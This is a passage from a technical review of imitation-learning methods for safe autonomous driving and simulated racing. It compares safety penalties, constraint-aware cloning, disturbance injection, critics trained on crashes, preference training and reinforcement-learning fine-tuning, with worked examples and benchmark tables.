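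### Whether a better demonstrator gives a better learner

A better demonstrator can raise the learner's driving score, but a higher score does not establish safer driving. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the Autopilot with Roach and kept the learning method the same, the learner's score rose from 43 to 66, largely because the car got stuck far less often. Its collisions with vehicles also rose, from 0.63 to 1.36 per kilometre, and those with other objects rose from 0.54 to 2.07. The collision rates varied widely between runs, so these increases are uncertain.

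The learner became much safer when it copied more of what Roach computed. Zhang and colleagues trained it to match Roach's action probabilities and internal representation of the scene, and also gave it the navigation command as an input. With the same demonstrator, vehicle collisions fell to 0.23 per kilometre and collisions with other objects to 0.08.

The more recent CARLA results show that the two sets of driving scores are only loosely connected. In the table, "earlier takeover rules" means Zhong and colleagues' version of a previous method, TakeVLA, without its reinforcement learning stage.

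| Learner | Demonstrator | Demonstrator, Bench2Drive | Learner, Bench2Drive | Demonstrator, Longest6 v2 | Learner, Longest6 v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues' baseline | PDM-Lite | 97.0 | 83.6 | 73 | 22.5 |
| Nguyen and colleagues' baseline | LEAD | 96.8 | 84.9 | 73 | 34.1 |
| SimLingo, earlier takeover rules | PDM-Lite | 97.0 | 87.6 | 73 | 36 |
| SimLingo, earlier takeover rules | RoG-Expert | 93.4 | 86.8 | 55 | – |
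| SimLingo, RoG-DAgger | RoG-Expert | 93.4 | 90.1 | 55 | 45 |

RoG-Expert drives worse than PDM-Lite, partly because it cannot use information about road users outside SimLingo's view, yet the best SimLingo learner in the table trained on it. The demonstrator alone does not explain that result, because the learner did not improve when Zhong and colleagues switched from PDM-Lite to RoG-Expert under the earlier takeover rules. They suspect that those rules trigger takeovers so early that the learner seldom reaches the situations where RoG-Expert's extra options would help.

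In the earlier error bounds, a stronger demonstrator lowers J(demonstrator), the demonstrator's own cost. If its strength comes from information the learner lacks, the learner's actions will also differ from the demonstrator's more often, so the total cost can rise or fall.

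## Safety penalties added to the imitation objective

Shang and colleagues use emergency braking to show why the direction of an error matters. If the learner's planned path runs a metre ahead of the human's, the car may hit the vehicle in front, whereas a path that lags a metre behind makes the car stop early. Squared error penalises both errors equally. Several methods keep the imitation objective but penalise errors towards danger more than errors away from it.

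### Penalties for running ahead and for overlap

The simplest change is to penalise the car more for getting ahead of the demonstrator than for falling behind. *Beyond Planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a road-driving system that plans and controls a car in CARLA. In braking situations, it penalises each metre ahead of the demonstrator four times as heavily as each metre behind, and it penalises driving faster than the demonstrator four times as heavily as driving slower.

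Suppose the demonstrator stopped in a share p of similar recordings and drove on in the rest, and the two outcomes lie D metres apart. A learner that always stops has an average loss of (1 − p)·D, while one that always drives on has an average loss of 4p·D. Stopping gives the lower loss once p exceeds 0.2. With equal weights, the learner would drive on until p reached 0.5, so in practice it would brake late.

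The full system succeeded in 90% of emergency-braking tests, compared with 78% for the same planner with a conventional controller. The uneven weights may have contributed little to this gain. When Wang and colleagues removed them and retrained, the driving score on 52 harder routes did not fall significantly.

Uneven weights also cannot remove a fault that the learner inherits. They scale errors relative to the demonstrator's path, so if the demonstrator brakes too late, a learner that brakes equally late receives no penalty. To discourage late braking, the penalty has to depend on the obstacle.

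*ChauffeurNet* (2018), from the self-driving company Waymo, describes an early penalty on how far the car's predicted outline overlaps other road users at each future moment. The recordings contained no collisions, so once the learner copied them well, the overlap was almost always zero and there was nothing left to penalize. The researchers therefore altered some recorded paths, shifting the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction and turning the car by up to 60 degrees. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, so they were in effect deliberate unsafe demonstrations. The researchers gave the altered examples a tenth of the normal weight to keep the learner from copying their swerves.

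The safety penalties did not work well when the learner also imitated every example. In 20 simulated approaches to a parked car, the learner hit it about half the time, and halving the weight on imitation did not help. Switching imitation off for a random half of the examples cut the collision rate to 10%. Behind a slow car, however, this version did worse than the one with the halved weight, because it sometimes tried to squeeze past and grazed the road edge.

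### Constraint-aware behaviour cloning

An overlap penalty responds only when the planned path touches something. A racing car can be doomed well before that, so Cao and colleagues penalize states from which the car probably cannot recover. Their loss for each recorded moment is

L = ‖π(y) − a‖² − λ · log p(next state is safe).

Here y is what the learner observes, π(y) is its action, a is the demonstrator's action, and p is an estimated probability. The weight λ sets how much safety counts relative to imitation. The second term is the rule of a run-time safety filter, turned into a cost.

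In the earlier example, the driver steers 0.1 towards a wall when 0.4 would have cleared it. Suppose p is 0.2 after the driver's action and 0.95 after the safe one. With λ = 1, copying the driver gives a loss of 0 + 1.61 = 1.61, while steering 0.4 gives 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14, so the safe action has the lower loss. If λ is below about 0.06, copying the driver has the lower loss.

Two further networks produce the probability. A dynamics model, trained on the recorded transitions, predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a safety critic estimates the probability that a state is safe. During training, the system feeds the learner's proposed action to the dynamics model, passes the predicted state to the critic, and works backwards to find which change in the action would raise the estimated probability. Both networks use the car's exact state, but they run only during training.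 The trained policy drives without them and can rely on a camera and speed measurements.

### Labelling states from completed and failed runs

Training the critic requires labels showing which recorded states were safe. Computing the true safe set is impractical for this car, so Cao and colleagues label states automatically by how each run ended. Every state in a successful run counts as safe, because the car continued from it without crashing. States in a failed run are ambiguous, because the car may have been safe until shortly before the crash.

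For each state in a failed run, the program finds all the safe states within a radius ρ. If the state lies inside their convex hull, the program leaves it out of the critic's training data. Otherwise, the program labels it unsafe.

The drawing shows a corner from above, with one character per metre. For simplicity, all the cars have the same speed and heading.

```
. . . . . . . o . # # # # #
. . . . . . . . . # # # # #
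R . . . . . . . . # # # # #
. . . . . . . . . Q # # # #
. . . . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . P . . . . o .
. . . . . . o . . . . . . .
```

.  track            #  off the track
o  state from a successful run
P, Q, R  states from failed runs
```

P and R are really safe. Q is unsafe, because the car has cut the corner and left the track.

| State | Label with ρ = 6 m | Label with ρ = 2 m |
|---|---|---|
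| P | Left out, correctly | Unsafe, wrongly |
| Q | Left out, wrongly | Unsafe, correctly |
| R | Unsafe, wrongly | Unsafe, wrongly |

With the large radius, the rubber band stretches across the inside of the corner and encloses Q, so the critic receives no signal that Q is unsafe. With the small radius, P has too few safe neighbours to surround it. R is too far from any successful run to be classified as safe with either radius. Cao and colleagues recommend starting with a large radius and shrinking it as successful runs cover more of the track.

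Labelling whole successful runs as safe makes sense for a lone car with predictable behaviour, because the run shows that the car could avoid a crash from every state in it. The method is much less reliable in traffic, because if a driver passes a blind gap at full speed and meets nobody, every state in that run would be labelled safe.

### Fifty laps in the racing simulator

Cao and colleagues tested the method in a racing simulation built on CARLA and compared it with DAgger, using the same network and the ordinary squared-error loss for DAgger. Both learned to follow the track at 1 metre per second from camera images and completed 50 laps in a row, but the constraint-aware version needed less training.

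When racing by camera, the constraint-aware policy completed 50 consecutive laps within 80 epochs, or rounds of training, while the ordinary policy never completed more than 10 in a row. The constraint-aware policy averaged 5.67 seconds a lap, 18% longer than the demonstrator's 4.81, probably partly because it kept well away from the walls.

The result depends on when training stops. Cao and colleagues stopped when the policy completed 50 laps for the second time. They advise against training longer for further improvement because performance repeatedly spiked at around 100 epochs. Every test began from the same state, and 50 clean laps give only a loose upper bound on the crash rate.

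The paper's method is meant to handle partly unsafe demonstrations, but its racing demonstrator was a controller built to respect the track limits. The ordinary learner therefore failed largely because it copied the controller imprecisely, and the comparison does not show whether the penalty can remove a fault that comes from the demonstrator.

### A demonstrator that hits pedestrians

*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) comes closer to testing that, in a toy simulation where a car circles a track and a pedestrian sometimes steps onto a crossing. When the pedestrian does, the demonstrator brakes with random strength, sometimes too weakly, and it hits the pedestrian in 18% of runs.

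The researchers trained policies to copy this driving under two constraints. The first required the car to brake at a rate of at least v²/(2d) whenever a pedestrian was visible, which is the minimum needed to stop in time at speed v with free distance d ahead. The second capped total acceleration at 2.5 in the simulation's units. The two can conflict, since a car travelling at 1.8 with 0.6 of free distance must brake at 2.7, which exceeds the cap.

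With only the acceleration cap, the learner hit the pedestrian in 31% of runs, more than the demonstrator did, because it could not brake hard enough. Enforcing the cap and the braking constraint with equal strength reduced this to 14%. When Andrews and colleagues gradually weakened the cap during training but kept the braking constraint at full strength, the learner had no collisions in 2,000 runs.

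A constraint can therefore override unsafe demonstrations, at least when someone can specify the right response and rank it above comfort. The experiment does not include a learner trained by imitation alone, so it is unclear how many of the demonstrator's collisions such a learner would have repeated. On a real road, measuring the distance to the pedestrian is also much harder than writing the formula.

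### Alternating imitation steps with safety steps

A weighted penalty can also leave the learned action unsafe, however large the weight. Suppose the demonstrator steers at 0.1, any angle of at least 0.4 is safe, and the loss for steering at angle x is (x − 0.1)² plus λ times the squared shortfall from 0.4. The loss is smallest at x = (0.1 + 0.4λ)/(1 + λ), which is 0.25 for λ = 1, 0.373 for λ = 10 and 0.397 for λ = 100. The angle gets closer to 0.4 as λ grows but never reaches it, and a large λ also forces training to take smaller steps.

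Cao and Borrelli avoid the compromise by separating the two aims. Their training repeats this cycle:

1. The network takes one ordinary imitation step towards the demonstrator's actions.
2. For a sample of states, a program finds the safe action nearest to the one the network currently proposes.
3. The network takes a step towards those safe actions.
4. Training repeats steps 2 and 3 several times, up to eight by the end, before the next imitation step.

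In the racing test, the program checked 57 candidate actions at each state. It accepted an action if the car could then steer back to the centre line while braking, without leaving a slightly narrowed track. As in the earlier method, the trained network drives without this check.

By their main theorem, the network's actions on the training states become safe in the limit as the number of safety steps per cycle grows. The theorem assumes that the safe actions at each state form a convex set, so that a mixture of two safe actions is also safe, and that the program finds the nearest safe action exactly. Imitation steps must also move the actions roughly as intended, and each safety step must move them mostly towards safety. The number κₛ measures how far a safety step strays. It is 0 for a perfect step and must stay below 1. Imitation steps have a similar number, κ.

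If κ + κₛ is also below 1, the theorem limits how far the result can end up from the best safe copy of the demonstrator. The limit is

(κ + κₛ) / (1 − κ − κₛ) · d,

where d is the distance between the demonstrator's actions and the nearest safe ones. If the two numbers add up to 0.2, the limit is a quarter of d, and if they add up to 0.9 it is nine times d. None of this covers states outside the training data.

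Racing does not meet the conditions because few states need correcting. The program changed the network's action in only 6% to 7.5% of sampled states. Since all the network's outputs depend on the same parameters, correcting the action at one state also shifts the actions at others, and 88% to 95% of the total squared change fell on states that needed no correction. That puts κₛ at about 0.94 or more, which leaves a very narrow range for κ. The set of accepted actions was also not convex, and testing 57 candidates finds the nearest accepted action only approximately.

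The method still worked well in the race. Its demonstrator often broke the limits on track position or heading, so this experiment does include inherited faults.

| Driver or training method | Runs with a violation | Mean lap (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 31 of 120 (25.8%) | 5.171 |
| Plain cloning | 55 of 360 (15.3%) | 5.144 |
| Cloning of corrected demonstrations | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 |
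| Weighted penalty, λ = 10 | 149 of 720 (20.7%) | 5.209 |
| Weighted penalty, λ = 0.1 (its best weight) | 21 of 360 (5.8%) | 5.136 |
| Alternating, safe actions found once per cycle | 44 of 720 (6.1%) | 5.142 |
| Alternating, safe actions found again at every step | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 |

The alternating method cut violations to 1% without slowing the car. Extra computation explains only part of this reduction, because a weighted penalty with the same number of safety calculations still had violations in 5.7% of runs. The alternating method also has a weight, which sets the size of its safety steps. It had violations in 12.7% of runs with weights of 1 or less and in 1.2% with weights of 10 or 100, so the weight must be large but needs little fine-tuning.

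Most of the benefit seems to have come through the training data. Like the 2025 method, this one uses DAgger, so the safety steps also affect which states enter the data. Cao and Borrelli trained a plain clone from scratch on the final data from runs of the alternating method. It had violations in 3.6% of runs, compared with 31% for a clone trained on data from plain DAgger runs. Early safety steps apparently kept the learner in parts of the track where the demonstrator's advice was sound. Cao and Borrelli did not repeat this test with data from the weighted penalty, so it is unclear whether the alternation was essential.

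The results matched the theory better on a simpler control problem, in which about 70% of the training states needed correction. The alternating method reduced violations to 1% or less within 3,800 training steps. With the weighted penalty, violations were still between 1% and 49% after 4,000 steps, depending on λ.

### Pushing the demonstrator towards danger

Both of Cao's methods need a way to judge whether an action is safe for the learner. Another approach leaves the imitation loss unchanged and collects more recordings of recoveries, so that errors near an obstacle count more in training. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) does this by disturbing the demonstrator's controls. Calculating the worst disturbance requires the equations of motion and becomes impractical beyond five or six state variables. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu,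 Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) introduces MPC-SafeGIL, which replaces this calculation with simulated trials.

At each moment of a demonstration, the system does the following:

1. It picks a random limit for the disturbance, up to a set maximum.
2. It simulates hundreds of possible control sequences and estimates which control would keep the vehicle farthest from a collision.
3. It pushes the controls in the opposite direction, as hard as the limit allows.
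4. It applies the demonstrator's action plus the push, but records only the demonstrator's action.

Suppose the demonstrator steers 0.10 away from a wall and a push of 0.06 towards the wall is added. The car steers only 0.04 away and drifts closer, but the recorded command is 0.10. The demonstrator then steers harder, so the recording includes a recovery that undisturbed driving would not have contained. An ordinary behaviour-cloning policy is then trained on the recorded pairs of states and steering commands.

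Qiu and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot crossing a field of obstacles. As they raised the maximum push from 30% to 50% and then 70% of the control range, the learner's collision rate fell from 37% to 34% and then 19%. In the F1TENTH racing simulator, where the maximum was 20%, the method had a lower collision rate than plain cloning, cloning with random disturbances, and DAgger. On an unfamiliar track, its policy covered 68 metres on average, against 26 for plain cloning and 49 for the better of two kinds of random disturbance. A small physical drone finished 9 of 12 flights without a collision when trained with the method, and 3 of 12 when trained with plain cloning.

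The approach can also work with human demonstrators. Ciftci and colleagues had a person fly a small drone while the system pushed it towards obstacles. The policy trained on these flights had no collisions in 20 test flights, whereas a policy cloned from undisturbed flights collided in 11. Doing the same with a person in a full-sized car would be hard to justify outside a simulator or an empty test track.

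Improving safety again reduced performance somewhat. In a simulated navigation task, Ciftci and colleagues cut the collision rate from 19% to 7% by tripling the maximum disturbance. Among the runs that stayed safe, the cost, which is higher when the robot reaches its goal less efficiently, rose by about 6%.

### If the demonstrator recovers badly

All these results depend on a demonstrator that can recover from dangerous states. Qiu and colleagues warn that too strong a push leads to states from which no recovery is possible, which makes the recordings less useful and can harm the learner. A demonstrator may also fail where recovery is possible. Their racing demonstrator, a pure-pursuit program, gave erratic and overly aggressive commands when DAgger queried it in states far from its planned path, so DAgger did worse than plain cloning. MPC-SafeGIL did not have this problem, perhaps because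 its modest pushes kept the car closer to the path.

If the demonstrator panics, the disturbances would add many bad recoveries to the data. Suppose emergencies make up 0.1% of ordinary recordings and 20% of disturbed ones, and the demonstrator steers the wrong way in a fifth of them. Bad recoveries then rise from 0.02% of the data to 4%. If the learner cannot tell which emergencies the demonstrator will handle badly, training with squared error teaches it to steer at 60% of the correct angle, as with the reversed labels in racing. Training on this data may still be better than having almost no examples of emergencies.

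A screen should check whether each recorded action would have been safe without the push. Deleting the runs that crashed is a poor remedy, because the push may have caused the crash while the demonstrator was steering correctly. Ciftci and colleagues suggest using a safety filter during data collection to catch failures the demonstrator cannot handle. If the filter's action also replaced the demonstrator's in the recording, the learner would copy a sound recovery. Cao and Borrelli's results with corrected demonstrations suggest this would help, though not enough by itself. Nobody seems to have tried MPC-SafeGIL with a deliberately faulty demonstrator, such as the racing programs with reversed steering.

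## Training on failures, preferences and rewards

Disturbing a demonstrator adds recoveries to the data, but the learner still receives only actions to copy. A crash shows that some of the actions before it were bad, but behaviour cloning has no way to use that information. More recordings of good driving do not make up for this. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) reported that pure imitation was not enough even with 30 million examples. *SafeAlign-VLA* (Tian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) notes that most driving systems built on vision-language models still rely on good demonstrations and rarely use bad ones.

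### A critic trained on crashes

Meng, Vemprala and colleagues (2023), in *ConBaT*, trained one part of a system to drive and another to recognize danger. The driving part clones safe runs only. The other part, a critic, gives each state a score C, which should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, like the barrier function h. The critic trains on safe and crashed runs, and someone only has to mark each run as one or the other. Its loss is the sum of three terms:

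- **Classification:** max(0, 1 − C) for safe states, and max(0, 1 + C) for unsafe ones.
- **Trend:** 5 · max(0, 0.9 · C(now) − C(next)) for every recorded step.
- **Prediction:** |F(now, action) − C(next)| for every recorded step.

The trend term penalizes violations of the barrier condition with γ = 0.1, so a positive score can fall by up to a tenth of its value per step without penalty. F is a second critic that predicts the next score from the current state and a proposed action. During driving, the policy proposes a steering angle. If F predicts a score below a threshold, the program changes the angle in up to three small steps, weighing the predicted danger against the size of the change.

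Meng and colleagues tested this on a simulated one-tenth-scale race car that received only its distance and angle from the centre line. They recorded 1,000 runs of about 100 steps each, and made 289 of them unsafe by randomly lowering the driving program's safety margin. They let each policy drive 128 times for up to 1,000 steps. On the training track, the policy without the critic crashed every time, after 175 steps on average, while the policy with the critic never crashed. On a second track, the policy with the critic again never crashed, while a clone with extra training on that track crashed in 97% of runs. On a third track, the policy with the critic crashed in 61.7% of runs.

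The driving part had copied only safe runs, so the crashes that the critic prevented came from copying errors rather than a demonstrator's faults. The critic might also correct faults copied from a demonstrator, since it evaluates an action regardless of its source, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Training the critic on only 5% of the unsafe runs was enough to reduce the crash rate on the training track to 5.5%. In a simulated office, where the car used laser measurements, a critic trained on 106 unsafe runs did better than all the other methods tested, including three kinds of reinforcement learning. However, a map of its scores showed that it rated an unsafe area of the office as safe.

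### Deciding which steps were at fault

A label on a whole run does not show where the mistake began. ConBaT labels only the last state of a crashed run as unsafe. It labels states more than 32 steps before the end as safe and leaves those in between unlabelled. In a 100-step run, 68 states are labelled safe, 31 are unlabelled and one is labelled unsafe.

The trend term makes the score start falling well before a crash. Suppose the score is 1 at step 68 and has to reach −1 at the crash. A sudden drop from 1 to −1 incurs a penalty of 1.9, before weighting. If the score first declines by 0.1 per step, which incurs no penalty, and drops sharply only at the end, the total penalty is about 1.03. With this gradual decline, the score falls below 0.2 at step 84, 16 steps before the crash, so a threshold of 0.2 gives the car time to react. The experiments are consistent with this explanation. In one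 series of tests, the car crashed in 4.7% of runs with a threshold of 0 and in 0.8% with a threshold of 0.2. In the office, a critic with a much weaker trend term did not improve on the plain policy.

The gradual decline in scores is an assumption about when danger began. On its own, the loss treats a car that drifted for a long time the same as one that swerved at the last moment. Safe runs through the same states partly correct this by pushing the scores there back up to 1.

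Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, assign blame by comparing runs. They start with a large mixed collection of skilful but not always safe runs, and a small set that someone has marked as undesired, such as recordings of drivers running red lights. A network gives every step a cost between 0 and 1, and the sum over a run, with later steps counting slightly less, is the run's cost K. For each pair of an undesired run N and a mixed run U, the loss is

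−log( e^K(N) / (e^K(N) + e^K(U)) ).

The loss is 0.13 if the undesired run has a cost of 3 and the mixed one a cost of 1, and 2.13 if the costs are swapped. Steps equally common in both sets don't help tell them apart, so training mostly raises the cost of steps typical of undesired runs. A second loss term makes the network represent steps from the same short stretch of driving similarly, which spreads a high cost to neighbouring steps. This helps if the mistake was in the approach to the red light, but it could also raise the cost of a good recovery.

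The policy then trains on an ordinary cloning term over the mixed collection and a term that penalizes actions leading to a high predicted future cost. The penalty gets more weight when the policy's actions have a higher predicted cost than the recorded ones. Burnwal and colleagues report that the method outperformed the best earlier one by a factor of nearly 2.8 on simulated robot tasks with speed limits or obstacles. None of these tests involved road driving.

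Comparing runs finds whatever the undesired runs have in common, which may not be the mistake. If all the red-light recordings come from night drives, the network can lower its loss by penalizing darkness. This is the same problem as with the dashboard light that comes on with the brakes. To avoid it, the mixed collection would have to include safe night drives.

### Unsafe paths close to the human's

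Planners that output a path for the next few seconds can avoid the problem of working out which action caused a crash, because a program can generate many paths from the same moment and score each one as a whole. If a human driver passes a parked van with half a metre to spare, planned paths 0.6 metres to either side of the driver's have the same imitation error, but the one nearer the van hits it and the other is safe.

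In *Beyond Imitation*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) developed a training method called BeyondDrive for cases like this. A generator turns random noise into unsafe paths close to the human driver's, and a sampling rule keeps them varied. The loss trains the planner to keep its path close to the human's and away from the unsafe ones. An existing planner, Latent TransFuser, scored 89.7 on the first version of NAVSIM when trained with this method, with a collision score of 98.7. Shang and colleagues list the same planner, trained only on human driving, at 83.8 and 97.4. Because some collisions earn half marks, these collision scores correspond to at-fault collisions in 1.3% to 2.6% of scenes with BeyondDrive, and in 2.6% to 5.2% without it.

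*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a similar method, NegWAM, and compared the two on one planner. For each training sample, NegWAM searches a fixed list of about 16,000 paths for those that average 0.3 to 1 metre from the human path over four seconds but get a total score of zero in that scene. It found at least one such path for 85.8% of the samples, so a small imitation error is a poor sign of safety.

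For each unsafe path, NegWAM adds the penalty

max(0, 0.9a − d),

where a is the distance from the unsafe path to the human path, and d is the distance from the unsafe path to the planner's path. Suppose the unsafe path lies 0.8 metres to the right of the human's. If the planner's path is halfway between them, the penalty is 0.72 − 0.4 = 0.32. If it lies 0.4 metres to the left of the human's, d is 1.2 and there is no penalty. On the human path itself the penalty is always zero, so this term never pushes the planner away from what the driver did. NegWAM also trains the network to rank the human path above the unsafe ones for the scene in view.

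Zhang and colleagues tested all three versions on navhard, a set of difficult scenes from NAVSIM v2. The first stage of the test uses real scenes, and the second uses generated scenes that follow on from them.

| Training | Collision score, stage 1 | Collision score, stage 2 | Drivable area, stage 1 | Drivable area, stage 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 96.8 | 79.5 | 88.7 | 75.8 | 37.7 |
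| BeyondDrive | 96.6 | 81.2 | 93.1 | 77.7 | 38.8 |
| NegWAM | 96.6 | 79.2 | 94.4 | 78.0 | 40.4 |

NegWAM and BeyondDrive both kept the car on the road more often, but only BeyondDrive improved a collision score, and only in the second stage. NegWAM's collision scores may not have improved because of how it chooses unsafe paths. A path shifted by less than a metre probably crosses the edge of the road more often than it hits another car. A path that hits an object such as a barrier can keep half its score, so NegWAM leaves it out of the unsafe training examples, which must have a total score of zero.

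In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, NegWAM raised the planner's overall score from 27.2 to 30.6, but the score improved only in easy scenarios, from 64.0 to 81.7. It fell from 16.1 to 15.8 in medium scenarios, from 16.1 to 14.2 in hard ones and from 12.6 to 10.8 in extreme ones.

NegWAM and BeyondDrive both treat the human's path as correct, so they can fix a planner's mistakes in copying the driver but not the driver's own bad habits. If the human drove too close to a cyclist, both methods still train the planner towards that path.

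### Staged failures with corrected labels

In SAFER, a system by Qu and colleagues, weak drivers get into trouble and a stronger program labels what to do. The system also uses the crashes themselves. Its data for the CARLA simulator contain 22 million steps, or about 613 hours of driving, with 30,566 collisions. Most of the collisions come from 13 partly trained versions of a driving program, with random errors added to their actions. In other runs, a script keeps the throttle on when the stronger program would brake, but only if there is still time to stop afterwards.

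The cloned policy learns from these runs by minimizing −log π(a*), where a* is the action that the stronger program recommends at each state, so it learns the correction rather than the mistake. A risk network learns from the recorded outcomes. It estimates the probability of a collision by each of the next 16 steps, which together span 1.6 seconds. Collisions are rare even in these data, so training gives them 20 times the weight of other outcomes.

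In recorded driving, hard braking often comes just before a crash, so the network could wrongly learn that braking is dangerous. Qu and colleagues therefore penalize the network whenever it predicts that adding braking to a manoeuvre increases the risk. This rule is a simplification, since a car that brakes can be hit from behind. They switched the penalty off for part of the training in a second simulator, where the other traffic replays recordings and cannot react.

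Every tenth of a second, a planner tries 135 possible manoeuvres in each of two rounds and scores them by

predicted reward − 50 · (average predicted collision probability over the 16 steps).

A collision that is certain from the first step costs 50 points. If it becomes certain only from the ninth step, it costs 25.

The researchers tested each version in 228 drives on 76 CARLA routes:

| Version | Vehicles hit per 100 km | Pedestrians hit per 100 km | Red lights run per 100 km | Routes completed without a collision |
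|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 27.9 | 19.5 | 1.3 | 38.6% |
| Planner without the risk term | 31.7 | 20.6 | 5.7 | 38.2% |
| Planner with the risk term | 28.3 | 12.7 | 4.3 | 50.4% |
| The same, refined on its own driving | 20.6 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 57.5% |
| Retrained with more pedestrian encounters | 16.0 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 61.8% |

Planning for reward alone made the car no safer than the cloned policy did, and the car ran far more red lights. A planner tends to choose manoeuvres whose value it overestimates. Suppose two manoeuvres are equally good, and each prediction is independently one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. At least one prediction is too high in three cases out of four, and the planner picks that manoeuvre, so it overestimates the value of its choice by half a point on average. Qu and colleagues prove this result in general and use it to argue for training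 on failures, which show the planner what happens when it chooses bad manoeuvres that look good.

Collisions with pedestrians fell by 72% and those with vehicles by 43% from the first version to the last. The final version still hit a vehicle or pedestrian about every 4.7 kilometres and got stuck in 11% of drives. It received the exact positions of other road users from the simulator instead of camera images. Refining it on its own driving raised the overall driving score in the towns where it had practised, but not in the two towns that supplied no training data.

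The table does not show how much the staged failures helped the cloned policy, because Qu and colleagues did not include a clone trained on ordinary driving. The labels are also imperfect because the stronger program, Roach, is a reinforcement-learning demonstrator that tends to collide after right turns. It collided 1,669 times in 278 hours of undisturbed driving for this dataset, about six times an hour. A clone can inherit those faults, but the risk network is partly protected because it learns from what happened rather than from Roach's labels.

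### Preferences between safe and unsafe paths

Training can show the policy two paths and make the better one more likely than the worse one, instead of penalizing a bad path by its distance. Chatbot developers use one such method, direct preference optimization (DPO), to train on pairs of better and worse answers. Shang and colleagues adapted it for driving in DriveDPO.

Their planner chooses among 8,192 candidate paths, which they obtained by grouping recorded human paths. Before any preference training, the planner learns to match a target distribution that combines similarity to the human with NAVSIM's rule-based score. The target probability of a path is proportional to

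e^(−0.1 · distance from the human path) · (NAVSIM score).

A path with a score of zero has a target probability of zero, however closely it follows the human's path. If one path is at distance 1 from the human's and scores 0.3, and another is at distance 5 and scores 0.9, their weights are 0.27 and 0.55. The safer path is therefore about twice as likely, even though it is farther from the human's.

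Preference training then repeats these steps:

1. The system samples 1,024 paths from the planner for one scene.
2. It picks the path with the highest target probability as the preferred one.
3. Among the sampled paths that score below 0.3, it picks the one closest to the human path as the rejected one.
4. It adjusts the planner to lower the loss −log σ(0.1 · [log r(preferred) − log r(rejected)]).

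Here r is the path's current probability divided by its probability under a fixed reference copy of the planner, and σ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If the planner doubles the probability of the preferred path and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. The rejected path has to look human because the planner would learn little from an obviously bad one, such as a path into a building.

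Shang and colleagues tested each part of the training on NAVSIM:

| Training | Collision score | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the human only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Rule-based score only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then pairs of best and worst paths | 98.4 | 97.5 | 94.6 | 83.5 | 89.3 |
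| Both, then pairs with a human-like unsafe path | 98.5 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

Preference training improved the collision score by 0.6 points, and simply pairing the best and worst paths accounted for 0.5 of that. Choosing the rejected paths more carefully mainly helped the car stay on the road. Compared with imitation alone, the full method cut the share of scenes in which the car left the drivable area from 8.8% to 1.9%, a much larger change than in collisions.

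DriveDPO was trained and evaluated with the same scoring rules, so it may have learned to satisfy those rules better than it learned to drive safely. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot capture every risk. On Bench2Drive, which uses different scoring and where the car's actions affect what happens next, DriveDPO succeeded on 30.6% of routes, compared with 30.0% for TCP, an earlier planner.

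The rules also limit how far preference training can correct unsafe demonstrations. Like the screens for recorded driving, they don't flag close following when nobody brakes, so the training would never reject such a path. Correcting such habits through preferences would require a judge stricter than the rules.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from the rewards its own driving earns, so nobody has to supply the right action or a pair of paths. Developers usually begin with an imitation policy, because one that starts from random actions crashes too early to learn much, as in the F1TENTH benchmark.

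In an early large-scale example for road driving, Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) trained one policy with both imitation and simple rewards on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. It sorted the test scenes by collision risk and reported substantially better safety and reliability than with imitation alone. In racing, Qiao and colleagues' behavior-cloned policy also became much safer on its training track after reinforcement learning with a collision penalty.

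*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives the general argument for this second stage. Imitation trains a car to drive like humans, so it tends to reproduce their biases. Training with a reward can target safety directly and could make the car safer than the drivers it first copied. The paper lists reward design, simulator realism and the cost of computation as obstacles.

Whether the second stage removes an inherited fault depends on how closely it ties the policy to the first. Many systems penalize departures from the imitation policy, and DriveDPO has a penalty of this kind too. For a single decision, suppose training maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The best policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to

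(probability under imitation) · e^(reward/β).

If the imitation policy rolls through a stop sign 199 times out of 200, the reward for stopping must exceed the reward for rolling by 5.3β before the two become equally likely. Reducing rolling stops to 1% requires a difference of 9.9β. A small β makes the habit easier to remove, but it also makes it easier for the policy to exploit mistakes in the reward. An action that the imitation policy never takes keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward, which excludes bizarre manoeuvres but also any useful evasive ones that no driver demonstrated.

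The reward has to set a penalty for collisions. If cutting into a gap gains g points and a collision loses c, a policy that maximizes average reward cuts in whenever the chance of a collision is below g/c. With g = 0.5 and c = 11, it cuts in at any risk below 4.5%. To deter it from a 1% risk, the penalty must be above 50. The reward in the SAFER experiments subtracts 1 plus the car's speed in metres per second, so a crash at 10 metres per second loses 11 points and one at 2 metres per second loses 3. In their office simulation, Meng and colleagues gave their reinforcement-learning policies 0.1 for each step without a collision and −3 for a collision. That works for a car that can only steer, but a car that could brake would earn the maximum reward by staying parked.

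Raising the collision penalty helps only if the simulator models the risk accurately. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, the policy learns that cutting in is safe, however large the penalty is.

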